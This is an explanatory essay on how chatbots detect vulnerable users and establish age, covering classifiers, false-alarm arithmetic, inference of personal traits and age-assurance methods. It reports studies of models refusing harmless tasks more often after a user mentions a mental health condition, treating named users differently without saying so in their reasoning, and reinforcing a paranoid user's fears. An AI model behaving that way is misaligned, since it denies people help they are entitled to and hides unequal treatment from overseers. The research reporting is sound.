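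Earlier messages can also change what a message means. Suppose the fifteen-year-old asks for low-calorie lunches, then asks how to make it look as if she has eaten dinner, and only then asks how long she can go without food. The last message is much more worrying than it would be alone. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes training ChatGPT to make such connections without overreacting in ordinary chats. But OpenAI admitted in 2025 that its safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. The model may therefore be least reliable late in a conversation, when it has the most evidence about the user. For example, ChatGPT might correctly suggest a helpline when someone first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that it should have withheld.

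Some signs of vulnerability are spread over several conversations. OpenAI introduced "safety summaries" in May 2026 to connect them. A model trained for safety reasoning writes short factual notes about earlier conversations, and ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and separates them from ChatGPT's general memory. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised on when to create a summary and how long to take it into account.

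OpenAI tested the changes on difficult invented conversations in which the risk became clear gradually. Within one long conversation, safe responses rose by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 16% in cases of harm to others. Across several conversations, the gains for GPT-5.5 Instant were 39% and 52%, respectively. OpenAI does not say whether these are relative gains or percentage points, and it gives no starting rates. A relative gain of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%, leaving either 40% or 10% of responses unsafe.

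The summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score is a concern because a mistake in a summary can affect later conversations, and the user may not know the summary exists. The system also covers only suicide, self-harm and harm to others so far. If it does not count an eating disorder as self-harm, the man could mention his relapse on Monday, open a new chat on Tuesday and get the figure.

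An AI company can use account history only for users who have accounts with it. When a companion app sends messages through the API, the app's developer decides how much of the earlier conversation to include. If the app sends only the last ten messages, a detector at the AI company has no access to what the user wrote last week.

### From text to a score to an action

Companies usually look for these signals with a classifier, which scores text much as a content filter does. People define a category, such as suicidal intent, and label example conversations as belonging to it or not. The classifier learns from these examples and then scores each new conversation, often between 0 and 1. A score above the company's threshold can trigger many actions besides blocking.

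Delusions are harder to define in this way than self-harm. OpenAI's mental health category covers signs of psychosis and mania, as well as milder signs such as isolated delusions. If a woman writes that her former husband always knows where she is, she may be ill, or he may have put a tracker in her car. The text could be identical in both cases, and a classifier cannot check whether there is a tracker.

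Expert judgement is also an imperfect standard. When clinicians assessed ChatGPT's replies in mental health conversations for OpenAI, they agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71–77% of the time. Although they were judging replies rather than users, people who label conversations for a classifier make similar judgements from the same kind of text.

On Claude.ai, Anthropic uses a small model to scan conversations as they happen. If it detects possible suicidal thoughts, the app shows a banner with sources of human support. Fiction about suicide can also trigger the banner, and according to Anthropic's protocol on suicide risk, so can a request for advice on helping someone else. The model therefore identifies conversations in which a helpline might be useful, not just those with users at risk. If a company reused its results to decide who gets careful answers, it would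 wrongly include people who are writing fiction or trying to help someone else.

The right threshold for acting on signs of vulnerability depends on how the action affects people flagged by mistake. Anthropic's *Crisis Helpline Support in Claude* explains that the company would rather offer support to someone who doesn't need it than miss someone who does. A low threshold makes sense here because showing the support banner by mistake does little harm. Users can dismiss it, it doesn't reappear for about two hours after they have seen it, and ignoring it doesn't affect their account.

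OpenAI's actions range from mild to intrusive. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a router that sends the parts of a conversation showing acute distress to a different model. Rerouting a user by mistake may do little more than slow the reply. Alerting a relative is more serious. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature for adults that can alert a person the user has chosen. An automated system flags the situation, and trained staff review it before anyone contacts that person.

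A classifier can also change the model's instructions mid-conversation. Anthropic can automatically add text to Claude's system message when it detects a likely attempt to create spam or malware. The same mechanism could add an instruction to leave out fasting times, although Anthropic does not give that example.

In August 2025, OpenAI reported that some content had got past its blocking system, usually because the classifier underestimated how severe it was, and that it was adjusting the thresholds. A lower threshold catches more of these cases, but it also catches more harmless conversations with similar scores. To reduce both kinds of error at once, OpenAI would need a classifier that better separates severe content from harmless conversations.

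Outsiders cannot easily tell how well current classifiers detect vulnerable users. Anthropic reports that its Claude 4.5 models responded appropriately to at least 98.6% of single test messages that involved clear risk. That figure measures Claude's replies, not how often the classifier that triggers the banner misses someone in crisis.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate classifier can be wrong most of the time it raises an alarm, because vulnerable users are rare. Let p be the base rate, s the share of vulnerable users whom the classifier catches, and f the share of everyone else whom it flags by mistake. The chance that an alarm is right is then

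ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

Suppose a classifier catches 90% of people at risk of suicide and clears 99% of everyone else. For a consumer app, the base rate can be OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. For bare API access, the assumed rate is 0.01%. The table shows the results for 100,000 users on each surface, both at this threshold and at a stricter one that catches only 60% of people at risk but clears 99.99% of the others.

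| Surface and threshold | People at risk | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer app, ordinary | 150 | 135 | 999 | 12% |
| Bare API access, ordinary | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| Consumer app, strict | 150 | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Bare API access, strict | 10 | 6 | 10 | 38% |

The classifier performs equally well on both surfaces, but at the ordinary threshold an alarm on the consumer app is about 13 times as likely to be correct. The strict threshold makes alarms far more reliable, but the classifier then misses 60 people at risk on the consumer app instead of 15. OpenAI acknowledges this trade-off and compares it to screening for a rare disease, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

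Whether it is enough for 12% of alarms to be right depends on how the model responds. Suppose it gently asks how the person is doing, which helps someone at risk by 50 units and bothers anyone else by 1. The earlier formula for the threshold, C/(C + H), then gives 1/51, or about 2%. The question is therefore worth asking after an ordinary alarm on the consumer app, but not on the bare API, where only 0.9% of alarms are right. Alerting a relative has a higher threshold. If an alert helps someone at risk by 500 units and a mistaken one does 100 units of harm, at least about 17% of alarms must be right, so an ordinary alarm on the consumer app would not justify it.

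The real difference between the surfaces may be larger. Many API replies go straight to a program that expects data in a fixed format, and an unexpected question about someone's feelings could break that program. Developers also send invented messages about suicide to check that their product responds well in a crisis, and these look exactly like real ones. The share of false alarms on the bare API could therefore be well above 1%.

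People in danger on the bare API still shouldn't be ignored. With the strict threshold, 38% of alarms there are correct, far above the 2% needed to justify asking a gentle question. A company could therefore respond only to the highest scores on that surface, such as those for an explicit plan.

Not all API traffic has a low base rate of vulnerable users. If 2% of a companion app's 100,000 users were at risk, the classifier's ordinary threshold would catch 1,800 of those 2,000 people and produce 980 false alarms, so 65% of alarms would be right. A company that switched off its classifier for all API traffic would lose it on apps like this, where its alarms are most often right.

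Scale limits how many of the alarms people can check. On an app with 800 million weekly users, the ordinary threshold would produce about 9 million alarms a week, 8 million of them false. If each took five minutes to review, the company would need nearly 19,000 full-time reviewers. A small team like the one OpenAI uses for Trusted Contact can therefore review only cases that have passed a much stricter test.

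Checking more often makes the problem worse. In the example, the classifier wrongly flags 1% of users in a week. If it instead wrongly flagged 1% of conversations, and each person had ten unrelated conversations a week, nearly 10% of users who were not at risk would get at least one false alarm. If 0.15% of users were at risk, they would make up at most about 1.5% of the people flagged. A company that advertises a classifier as 99% accurate should say whether that figure is per message, per conversation or per person.

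### What models can infer about people

A general language model can guess many things about a writer, whereas a classifier detects one kind of danger. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) showed this with real profiles from Reddit, a discussion site. The models it tested inferred attributes such as location, income and sex with up to 85% accuracy on the first guess and up to 95% with three guesses, at about a hundredth of the cost of paying people to do it.

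Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, applied the idea to health. They took 240 profiles from a US national health survey, divided equally among people in low, moderate and serious distress. One model, told to keep personal information private, played each person in a chat about their troubles, and another played the chatbot. A separate model then tried to reconstruct the profile from the conversation alone.

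It could recover 33–41% of each profile, and its first guesses were right 76.5% of the time. All but one of the 240 conversations exposed at least one sensitive fact about mental health, and 45% exposed all six that the researchers considered most sensitive. Exposure was not concentrated in longer conversations or among the most distressed people.

These numbers probably overstate what a model could learn from ordinary users. The simulated person had the whole profile in its instructions and may have dropped hints that a real person would not. Wang and colleagues did find that the simulated users disclosed about as much overall as people in real counselling transcripts. But every conversation was about mental health, so the study provides little evidence about what a model could learn from someone who sends a single question about fasting.

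Results from real chat histories are weaker. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users openly stated facts such as their age or gender, then asked a model to infer these facts from the rest. The model's F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and fall with both missed cases and false ones, were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age group. It classified half of the women as men and correctly identified none of the users aged 45 or over. The researchers traced these errors to stereotypes, such as assuming that users who ask technical questions are men and that users with current interests are young.

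*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) found even less in conversations that study participants had with chatbots. Predictions of users' demographic groups from two models' internal states generally beat guessing in some later layers, but the F1 scores for one model mostly stayed below 0.3. This version of F1 weights every group equally, so failure on small groups lowers the score a lot.

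The studies are easier to reconcile if models are mostly accurate about people who fit common patterns and have written a lot. That would make vulnerability hard to detect, since vulnerable users are a small group and many of them look like everyone else. It would also be a reason not to rely on a model's guess when better information exists. Zaman and Garimella's model placed about a quarter of Nigerian users and half of Pakistani users in the wrong country, often the United States or Britain. If an app chose helplines from such guesses, it would give many people a number they could not use. Anthropic's banner uses the person's location instead.

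### The model's internal picture of its user

A model's unstated guess about its user can affect its answer. Researchers have looked for such guesses in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They often use a linear probe, a simple formula trained to predict something, such as the user's age, from those numbers.

Chen and colleagues trained probes of this kind on Llama-2-Chat-13B in 2024. The probes predicted age, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94–98% accuracy, and the team built a dashboard where people could see and change the model's picture of them. But *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a much simpler method, which uses only the words and letter sequences in the users' messages, reaches 91–98% on the same conversations. Language models wrote those conversations while playing users with a given attribute, and they made the attribute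 obvious. A probe could therefore succeed by picking up the wording alone, so the probes' accuracy cannot prove that the model had formed a picture of the user, though it may have.

We get better evidence by changing a model's supposed picture of the user and observing what the model does. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, asked three small open-weight models multiple-choice questions about the people in tens of thousands of conversations. They treated the answers as the models' beliefs about the user, whether or not the answers were true, and learned to read and alter the matching activations.

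Holmov and colleagues then gave Llama-3.1-8B harmful requests and shifted its internal representation of the user's intent from hostile towards harmless, without changing the wording of the requests. The refusal rate fell from 98% to 62%. Random changes of the same size had a much weaker effect, and so did changing the user's apparent gender. So a model's representation of the user influences refusals, at least in one small model. Whether an inferred illness or crisis has a similar effect remains open.

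Their work also casts doubt on the common practice of testing adjusted caution with prompts that state the user's vulnerability. Probes trained on prompts that stated facts about the user scored 0.98–0.99 on similar prompts but only 0.39–0.43 on natural conversations. A model may therefore represent a user who says "I am depressed" differently from one whose depression it infers from an hour of conversation. A company that tests only explicit statements could learn little about the harder case, in which the model must infer the vulnerability.

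An accurate inference can also make an answer worse. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces the user's unfounded fears. Models learn to adapt to the people they talk to, and unless trained otherwise, they may adapt to a frightened person by agreeing that there is something to fear.

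### Protection or just a worse answer

An assistant that changes its answer because of who is asking protects that person only if the usual answer could have harmed them and the change makes that harm less likely. Leaving out a fasting time protects the man with the eating disorder in this way, but refusing to sort his spreadsheet because he once mentioned his illness does not.

*Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents* (Yildirim, 2026) tested whether models make this distinction. Yildirim gave AI agents 176 harmful tasks and harmless versions of them. Each task came with no information about the user, a short biography of a project coordinator who likes reading and films, or the same biography plus "I have a mental health condition." The table shows how often three Claude models refused the harmless tasks.

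| Model | No biography | Biography | Biography and condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.4% | 13.1% | 15.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.3% | 27.8% | 32.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27.8% | 38.1% | 46.0% |

For Opus, more than half of the rise came from the biography, which contained nothing sensitive. The extra effect of the mental health sentence was usually modest and not always statistically significant across the models. Sentences about a physical disability or a chronic illness did not consistently have the same effect in a smaller test, so the increase may be specific to mental health.

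The result could arise because a model applies stricter rules to anyone who seems vulnerable, or because a safety filter reacts to the words "mental health". Yildirim does not claim that stigma explains it. Whatever the cause, the additional refusals of harmless tasks look much more like a loss of quality than protection. Most models also refused harmful tasks more often, which may have prevented some misuse, but the disclosed condition was no reason to suspect misuse.

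Yildirim builds on the 2024 paper *LLM targeted underperformance disproportionately impacts vulnerable users* by Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara. If disclosing an illness leads to worse service, people will learn not to mention it, and the model will lose its clearest sign of vulnerability. A company can check for worse service by testing the same disclosure with requests where the illness matters, such as the fasting question, and with requests where it doesn't. If caution rises equally in both, the model is reacting to the mention of illness rather than to the risk.

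Such a test needs to compare the content of replies as well as count refusals. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models* (2026), gave Claude Sonnet 5 the same borderline requests from 280 named users. Claude refused well-known AI figures outright about as often as it refused ordinary people, but the content of its replies varied. Compared with an average member of the public, Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training, got substantive help 8.1 percentage points more often. The linguist Emily Bender got it 13 points less often, and Claude was suspicious of her 14 points more often.

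These users were famous, not vulnerable, so the numbers do not apply to vulnerable users, but differences in how a model treats vulnerable users would probably also be hard to notice. In the main tests on Claude, Zhong and colleagues found that Claude mentioned recognising the user in its written reasoning in only 0.84% of trials. A company checking that reasoning for unfair treatment would have found almost nothing. Users would not have noticed either, since each person sees only their own answer.

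### The privacy of inferred health

One privacy objection to this kind of inference is that a user who asks about fasting has not told anyone that they have an eating disorder. A system that infers one creates new health information, which the user did not choose to share and which may be wrong. Wang and colleagues distinguish between disclosure, which is what people communicate, and exposure, which is what a system can work out from it. People can control what they disclose by choosing their words, but they have little idea how much a system can infer. Some also wrongly assume that a chatbot offers the same confidentiality as a therapist.

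There are good reasons for a chatbot to notice unstated signs of distress, but they do not justify recording those signs or showing them to other people. A model has to interpret messages to answer them, and ignoring every such sign would be dangerous. Nor does noticing invade someone's privacy, any more than it does when a friend notices that they sound low. But an employee who accepts that a workplace chatbot responds gently to a worrying message might still be horrified to find "possible suicide risk" in a log that a manager can open.

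One design therefore limits inference to the current conversation. The model uses what the man has written to decide how to answer him, but carries nothing over to a new chat. This prevents the system from recognising danger that builds up over several conversations. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to detect such danger, and as a compromise OpenAI restricts them to rare, serious situations and lets them expire. That protects privacy better than a permanent health profile, but how much better depends on whether the summaries last a few days or a year, and OpenAI's announcement does not give the length.

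A company can also avoid storing labels such as "eating disorder", because a list of labelled people is easy to search and misuse if someone steals or buys the database. But this helps much less if the company keeps the conversations. Zaman and Garimella removed what users had said about themselves and could still infer much of it from the remaining text. Anyone who bought Character.AI's chats could use a classifier to create the missing labels in an afternoon. The company would have to delete the conversations too for the missing labels to offer meaningful protection.

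A model's behaviour can reveal even hidden information. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method called UMPeek, which infers from a personalised assistant's choices what it has retained about someone, using follow-up questions to resolve doubts. A parent or partner who borrowed the man's phone could do something similar by asking for diet advice and noticing that the app never gave a number. The defences the researchers tested could make such information harder to recover but could also make the personalisation less useful.

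Telling users about an inference gives them a chance to object to it. Anthropic's banner partly does this, because users can see that something in the conversation triggered it. Anthropic does not send their conversations to the helplines. With Trusted Contact, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the person they have chosen, and any message to that person leaves out the details of the chat. Users get no such notice when a model leaves a figure out of its answer as a precaution and doesn't say so.

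However, the model has to be tactful when it tells users that it is withholding something. "We think you may have an eating disorder" would be alarming if it were false and could drive the man away if it were true. The model could instead say that it leaves out fasting times when a conversation suggests they might be risky, and invite the user to correct any misunderstanding. The healthy father preparing for a sponsored fast could then explain his situation, and the man would know that a figure was missing without being given a diagnosis.

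## Establishing a user's age

Companies try harder to establish age than any other source of vulnerability before a user asks a question, because a passport can confirm someone's age, while a chatbot cannot check whether someone with an eating disorder has relapsed. Some laws also require companies to establish users' ages. The result often determines which version of a product a user gets, so a mistake affects every conversation on the account, not just one about a sensitive topic such as fasting.

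There are five main methods of age assurance:

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | How it usually fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A birth date or a ticked box | The age the user chose to give | Children lie |
| Age prediction | Account details and behaviour | An estimate of whether the user is under 18 | Some adults behave like teenagers, and some teenagers like adults |
| Facial age estimation | A photo or video of a face | An age in years, or a yes or no | People look older or younger than they are |
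| Identity document | A photo of the document, often with a selfie | A date of birth | The user has no document or borrows one |
| Device signal | The age recorded on a phone or app store account | An age or age group | The record is false, or someone else is holding the phone |

A user's claim to be 15 is stronger evidence than a claim to be 25. Hardly any adults pretend to be 15, so a company can believe a user who says she is. But suppose 100 of an app's 1,000 users are minors, and 40 of them enter an adult's birth date. Then about 4% of the 940 users who say they are adults are minors, and the company needs another method to find them.

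### How ChatGPT predicts age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans in January 2026. A model estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long the account has existed, when its owner is usually active, usage patterns over time and the user's stated age. A current OpenAI help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics users discuss.

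Each of these signals is weak alone. A teacher who asks about ninth-grade algebra every afternoon is asking about the same topics at the same hours as a pupil. A sixteen-year-old who has had an account for three years and debugs code at midnight could pass for an adult programmer. Combining the signals probably works better than using text alone. When Zaman and Garimella had a model infer facts about people from their chat histories, it did worse on age group than on gender or country.

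If OpenAI is not confident about someone's age or has incomplete information, it defaults to the safer, teenage version. Taken literally, this rule would give every new account the teenage version, because a new account has no history. Presumably OpenAI relies mostly on the stated age at first. The default also implies that OpenAI will restrict some accounts whose owners are probably adults, but its announcement doesn't say how confident it must be to treat someone as an adult.

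The prediction can override the birth date a user gave at sign-up, and it can change later. Someone who has used the adult version for a year may be moved to ChatGPT for Teens, and OpenAI then emails them and prompts them to verify their age. Repeating the prediction helps to catch minors as their history grows, but, as with crisis detection, each new check can also misjudge more adults. The number of misjudged adults should grow slowly, because an account's history changes little from month to month and the system would tend to flag the same adults again.

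Adults can appeal OpenAI's age prediction through Persona, a separate company that verifies identities. Depending on the country, Persona asks for a live selfie, a government document or both. If it uses a document, it checks the date of birth and whether the selfie matches the photo. Persona deletes the images within seven days. OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an age estimate, and it stops running age prediction on an account once the user has verified their age.

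The appeal mostly corrects the mistake of flagging an adult as a minor, because that adult has a reason to verify their age. A fifteen-year-old who gets the adult version has a reason to keep quiet, and her parents can't correct the error themselves because OpenAI lets only the account holder verify an age.

This imbalance could also affect what the system learns. OpenAI says it uses the rollout to learn which signals improve accuracy. Australia's government-funded trial of age checks found that inference works best with "well-labelled behavioural signals" (Age Check Certification Scheme, *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part E*, 2025). If most people who confirm their age are adults disputing a flag, OpenAI will get good labels for them but few for teenagers who resemble adults.

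Since August 2026, OpenAI has used its age prediction to decide who gets ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* explains that anyone who says they are 13 to 17, or whom the system estimates to be under 18, goes into it automatically. Teenagers do not need a new account (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). Because OpenAI shows no ads to users it predicts are under 18, it has a financial reason to flag fewer people, which conflicts with its promise to choose the safer version when in doubt.

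### Reported errors and adult content

OpenAI conceded before the launch that even the most advanced systems would sometimes struggle to predict age. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's system had mistaken minors for adults in about 12% of tests, according to NDTV. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* puts the number of underage ChatGPT users at 100 million a week. If the error rate held for all of them, the system would treat about 12 million minors as adults. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the error rate was standard for the industry and that such checks could never be foolproof.

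The 12% figure dates from early 2026, and OpenAI may have improved the system since. It also doesn't show which minors the system missed. Treating someone as an adult two months before their eighteenth birthday probably does little harm, but treating a 13-year-old as one could do a lot. The figure counts both mistakes equally.

A rate of missed minors also means little without the share of adults wrongly flagged, because a system that flagged everybody would miss no minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that some adults had been placed under teenage restrictions and saw verification as an invasion of their privacy. Such complaints show that adults are sometimes wrongly flagged, but not how often.

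The error rate received so much attention because OpenAI planned to rely on age prediction for a riskier purpose, allowing adults to have erotic conversations with ChatGPT. Altman announced this change in October 2025 and said OpenAI was confident it could keep minors out. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* called age verification a necessary first step towards opening restricted content to adults. In January 2026, OpenAI's wellbeing advisers unanimously opposed the plan. They argued that erotica could foster unhealthy dependence and that minors would inevitably get around the protections, according to The Decoder.

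The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed the feature twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March after staff, advisers and investors objected. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

An age predictor can be accurate enough for one purpose but not for another. Before January 2026, a teenager who entered a false birth date got the adult version of ChatGPT. A predictor that identifies even half of those teenagers is an improvement, and the ones it misses are no worse off. But if OpenAI added erotic conversations to the adult version, every minor the predictor missed would gain access to something ChatGPT had previously refused to everyone.

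### Moving the threshold

Suppose 100 of an app's 1,000 users are minors. An age predictor that misses 10% of minors and wrongly flags 5% of adults protects 90 minors, misses 10 and restricts 45 adults. Adults make up a third of the 135 people it flags.

The company can change these numbers by moving the threshold. The error rates below are invented.

| Threshold | Minors protected | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Share of flagged users who are adults |
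|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (misses 30% of minors, flags 1% of adults) | 70 | 30 | 9 | 11% |
| Middle (misses 10%, flags 5%) | 90 | 10 | 45 | 33% |
| Low (misses 3%, flags 15%) | 97 | 3 | 135 | 58% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle protects 20 more minors and restricts 36 more adults, fewer than two adults per minor. Lowering it from middle to low protects only seven more minors and restricts another 90 adults, about 13 per minor. A company that would restrict up to five adults to protect one minor should therefore choose the middle threshold.

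An easy appeal makes a low threshold more attractive. If two-thirds of the 135 adults verified their age, only 45 would stay restricted, the same number as with the middle threshold and no appeals. But the other 90 would have had to submit a selfie or a document.

The share of flagged users who are actually adults also depends on how many minors use the product. On an employer's tool where only 10 of 1,000 users are minors, such as apprentices, the predictor at its middle threshold would flag nine minors and about 50 adults. On a homework app where 600 of 1,000 users are minors, it would flag 540 minors and 20 adults. The employer already has a more reliable record of its staff's ages, so age prediction there would mostly add errors.

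Even in the original example, a third may understate how often the predictor is wrong when it overrules a user's stated age. If 60 of the 100 minors gave their real age, the app needs no prediction for them. Among the 940 users who say they are adults, the predictor would flag 36 minors and 45 adults, so more than half of the people it overruled would have told the truth. Even that assumes that minors who lie about their age are as easy to detect as those who don't.

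### How accurately software judges a face

When an adult appeals with a selfie, software estimates their age from the image. Developers train the software on photos of people whose ages they know. Unlike face recognition, it doesn't need to identify anyone, and the company can delete the photo afterwards.

The US standards institute NIST continually tests software that estimates age from photos of faces. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), which NIST updated until August 2025, used about eleven million photos from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. On visa photos, the best algorithm's average error fell from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years in 2024.

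An error of that size makes a strict cutoff at 18 unreliable, so services often add a buffer. Under a rule that Hanaoka and colleagues call Challenge-25, anyone the software estimates to be 25 or over gets through, and everyone else has to prove their age in another way. The table shows how often three of the 33 algorithms wrongly let minors through when tested on immigration office photos. These three algorithms had the lowest, median and highest rates for 17-year-olds.

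| Developer | Age 14 | Age 16 | Age 17 | Age 17, line at 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idemia | 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.9% | 0.7% |
| Ondato | 1.5% | 4.7% | 7.8% | 1.8% |
| Hangzhuo AIlu | 24.6% | 44.4% | 52.2% | 26.3% |

So a company's choice of supplier can matter more than the cutoff it sets. No algorithm in those results is listed under Persona's name, so the results don't show how well Persona's selfie check works for ChatGPT.

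A buffer inconveniences many adults even if the software is excellent. If adults were spread evenly over the ages from 18 to 71, 14% of them would need to provide more proof under Challenge-25 with Idemia's algorithm. A perfect algorithm would reduce that only to 13%, because seven of those 54 ages are below 25. On a chat app where a third of the adults were aged 18 to 24, a third would have to show a document even if the software were perfect.

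The errors also vary by sex and region of birth. Most algorithms judged 17-year-old girls to be 25 or over more often than boys of the same age. Among 17-year-olds born in East Asia, Yoti's newest algorithm let through 12% of girls and 2% of boys. Innovatrics' newest let through 17% of girls born in East Africa but almost no boys born in Eastern Europe. For the fasting question, these errors are more frequent in the group at higher risk, because eating disorders are more common among young women.

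These gaps are shrinking. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the newest algorithms in NIST's May 2026 results had lower average errors and smaller differences between groups. The lowest rate of minors getting through Challenge-25 was 1.7%, give or take one percentage point.

Age may be harder to estimate from selfies than from official photos. For people aged 18 to 24, Yoti's newest algorithm was off by an average of 2.4 years in police mugshots but 4.3 years in webcam photos taken at the border. Hanaoka and colleagues did not test people who wore makeup to look older or who tried again after failing.

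A minor who fails a selfie age check might pass by trying again. NIST ran the algorithms on 1,991 of the artist Noah Kalina's daily self-portraits. Even the steadiest algorithm's errors varied by about two years, although he posed the same way each time. If a 17-year-old had an independent 7.8% chance of passing with each selfie, they would have a 33% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. But the algorithms also tended to overestimate Kalina's age for years at a time, so the errors aren't purely random. Depending on how old they look, some teenagers may pass on the first try and others may never pass.

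### Australia's trial

Australia's trial covered a wider range of methods. According to the Australian Government, it assessed over 60 technologies from 48 vendors, including document checks, age estimates from faces and hand movements, and inference from existing information. The main report, the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* (2025), concluded that age assurance could be private, efficient and effective, but that no single solution suited every context.

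That conclusion is mostly about whether a country could introduce age checks, but a company also needs to know how many people a particular check would misjudge. Biometric Update reports that the trial found a "grey zone" of two to three years on either side of an age limit, where estimates were less certain. A service that wants to be confident its users are over 18 should therefore probably set the threshold for facial estimation at about 21. Systems also consistently underperformed at the threshold of 13, which is ChatGPT's minimum age.

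John Pane, the chair of the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025 over concerns about the preliminary report and press release. His organisation said the evidence contradicted some of the favourable claims about the technology. The trial's findings and this criticism can both be correct if the checks work well for most people but badly for those close to the age limit.

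### What the checks cost

A document check avoids the grey zone because it compares a verified date of birth with today's date, as the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part C* explains. But it creates a collection of identity documents that someone could steal, and the longer the verification service keeps them, the more a thief could take. A service that received documents from 20,000 people a day would hold about 140,000 people's documents if it deleted them after seven days, and more than seven million people's if it kept them for a year.

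Age prediction reduces this risk because most adults never have to show a document. In the example with 1,000 users, at most 45 of the 900 adults would need to verify their age. But OpenAI analyses everyone else's behaviour to estimate their age. Where verification is available, users can opt out of this analysis by verifying, so they must choose which kind of information to give up. Altman acknowledged that asking adults for identity documents compromises their privacy, but considered it "a worthy tradeoff".

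Some adults have none of the photo documents Persona accepts, which are passports, driving licences, national identity cards, and residence and work permits. Where a selfie is enough, a 40-year-old without one of these can still verify their age, but a 19-year-old who looks 16 may fail the selfie check and have no document to use instead. In Italy, where Persona may ask for both a selfie and a document, the lack of a document could block the 40-year-old too.

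### Getting round the checks

A selfie check estimates the age of whoever is in front of the camera, so a fifteen-year-old could ask her 24-year-old brother to take the check in her place. Requiring a document that matches the face makes this harder, because he would also have to submit his own passport, but he could still do it if he were willing.

OpenAI stops predicting a user's age once the account is verified, so a child who passes verification with an adult's selfie could keep the adult version permanently. OpenAI could continue the predictions and act only on very strong signs that a verified account belonged to a child. That would catch some children who used an adult's selfie, but adults could no longer end the analysis of their behaviour by proving their age.

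Shared accounts cause the same error without any deception. Suppose a father verifies his age and uses ChatGPT for work, and his daughter uses the same account for homework after school. She gets the adult version, even though the company was right about his age. If he hadn't verified, the company might have given them both the teenage version based on the mix of topics and hours, and the model would have withheld things from him unnecessarily. A company could avoid this by making it easy to add separate profiles for family members.

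Teenagers' incentive to evade an age check depends on what they would lose. On ChatGPT, a user flagged as a minor keeps the app but loses some content and features. Character.AI announced that minors could no longer have open-ended chats, so a teenager who admits her age there loses the main reason to use it. Some will probably register again as adults, which would make the app's count of minors even less reliable.

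Anthropic doesn't allow minors on its own consumer apps, so it doesn't need to design a teenage version, but this makes mistakes about age more serious. If it closed the accounts of people it judged to be under 18, a wrongly flagged adult would lose access completely instead of getting more careful answers. Under the earlier formula, this larger loss means a higher threshold for flagging someone as a minor, so an adults-only app might reasonably miss more minors than ChatGPT does. Its model would then answer those minors as adults unless something in the conversation revealed their age.

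### Users behind a developer's product

Extending ChatGPT's age prediction to apps built on the API would be difficult. All of an app's users share the developer's account, so OpenAI cannot identify one teenager's pattern of after-school use unless the developer labels each user's messages. Persona's appeal process is also of little use if OpenAI has no relationship with the person who needs to appeal.

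The developer could estimate users' ages itself from their account data and the times they use the app. But training a good predictor takes many accounts whose users' real ages are known, and a small firm has few. It could buy facial age estimation, but many users would leave when asked to turn on a camera, so trying to protect minors may lose the developer customers to apps that don't check.

Google bans apps for minors from using its API, and it can enforce the ban by looking at an app, without checking anyone's age. But the ban doesn't help identify a fifteen-year-old who asks a recipe app meant for adults how long she can go without food.

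Device-level signals could help more. Hanaoka and colleagues list age data from a trusted device as an age-assurance method. A parent could enter a child's birth date once when setting up a phone, and the operating system or app store could then give each app the user's age group, such as 13 to 15, 16 to 17 or adult. A developer could put this in the system message so that the model has it before the first question.

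A single age signal from the device would spare small developers from building their own checks and collecting documents from users. It would also make protection more consistent. If a fifteen-year-old used ten apps, each with a separate check that missed 10% of minors, there would be a 65% chance that at least one treated her as an adult. With a single device signal, all ten would get the same answer about her age, whether right or wrong.

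Giving every app the same age signal also has risks, because one error would affect all of them. If a child set up the phone herself and entered a false birth date, every app would treat her as an adult. An adult using his son's old phone might be treated as a child in every app until he found the right setting. Even a reliable signal would identify children to every app, including apps whose developers wanted to exploit that information. Sending only an age group, and only to apps with a reason to request it, would reduce that risk.

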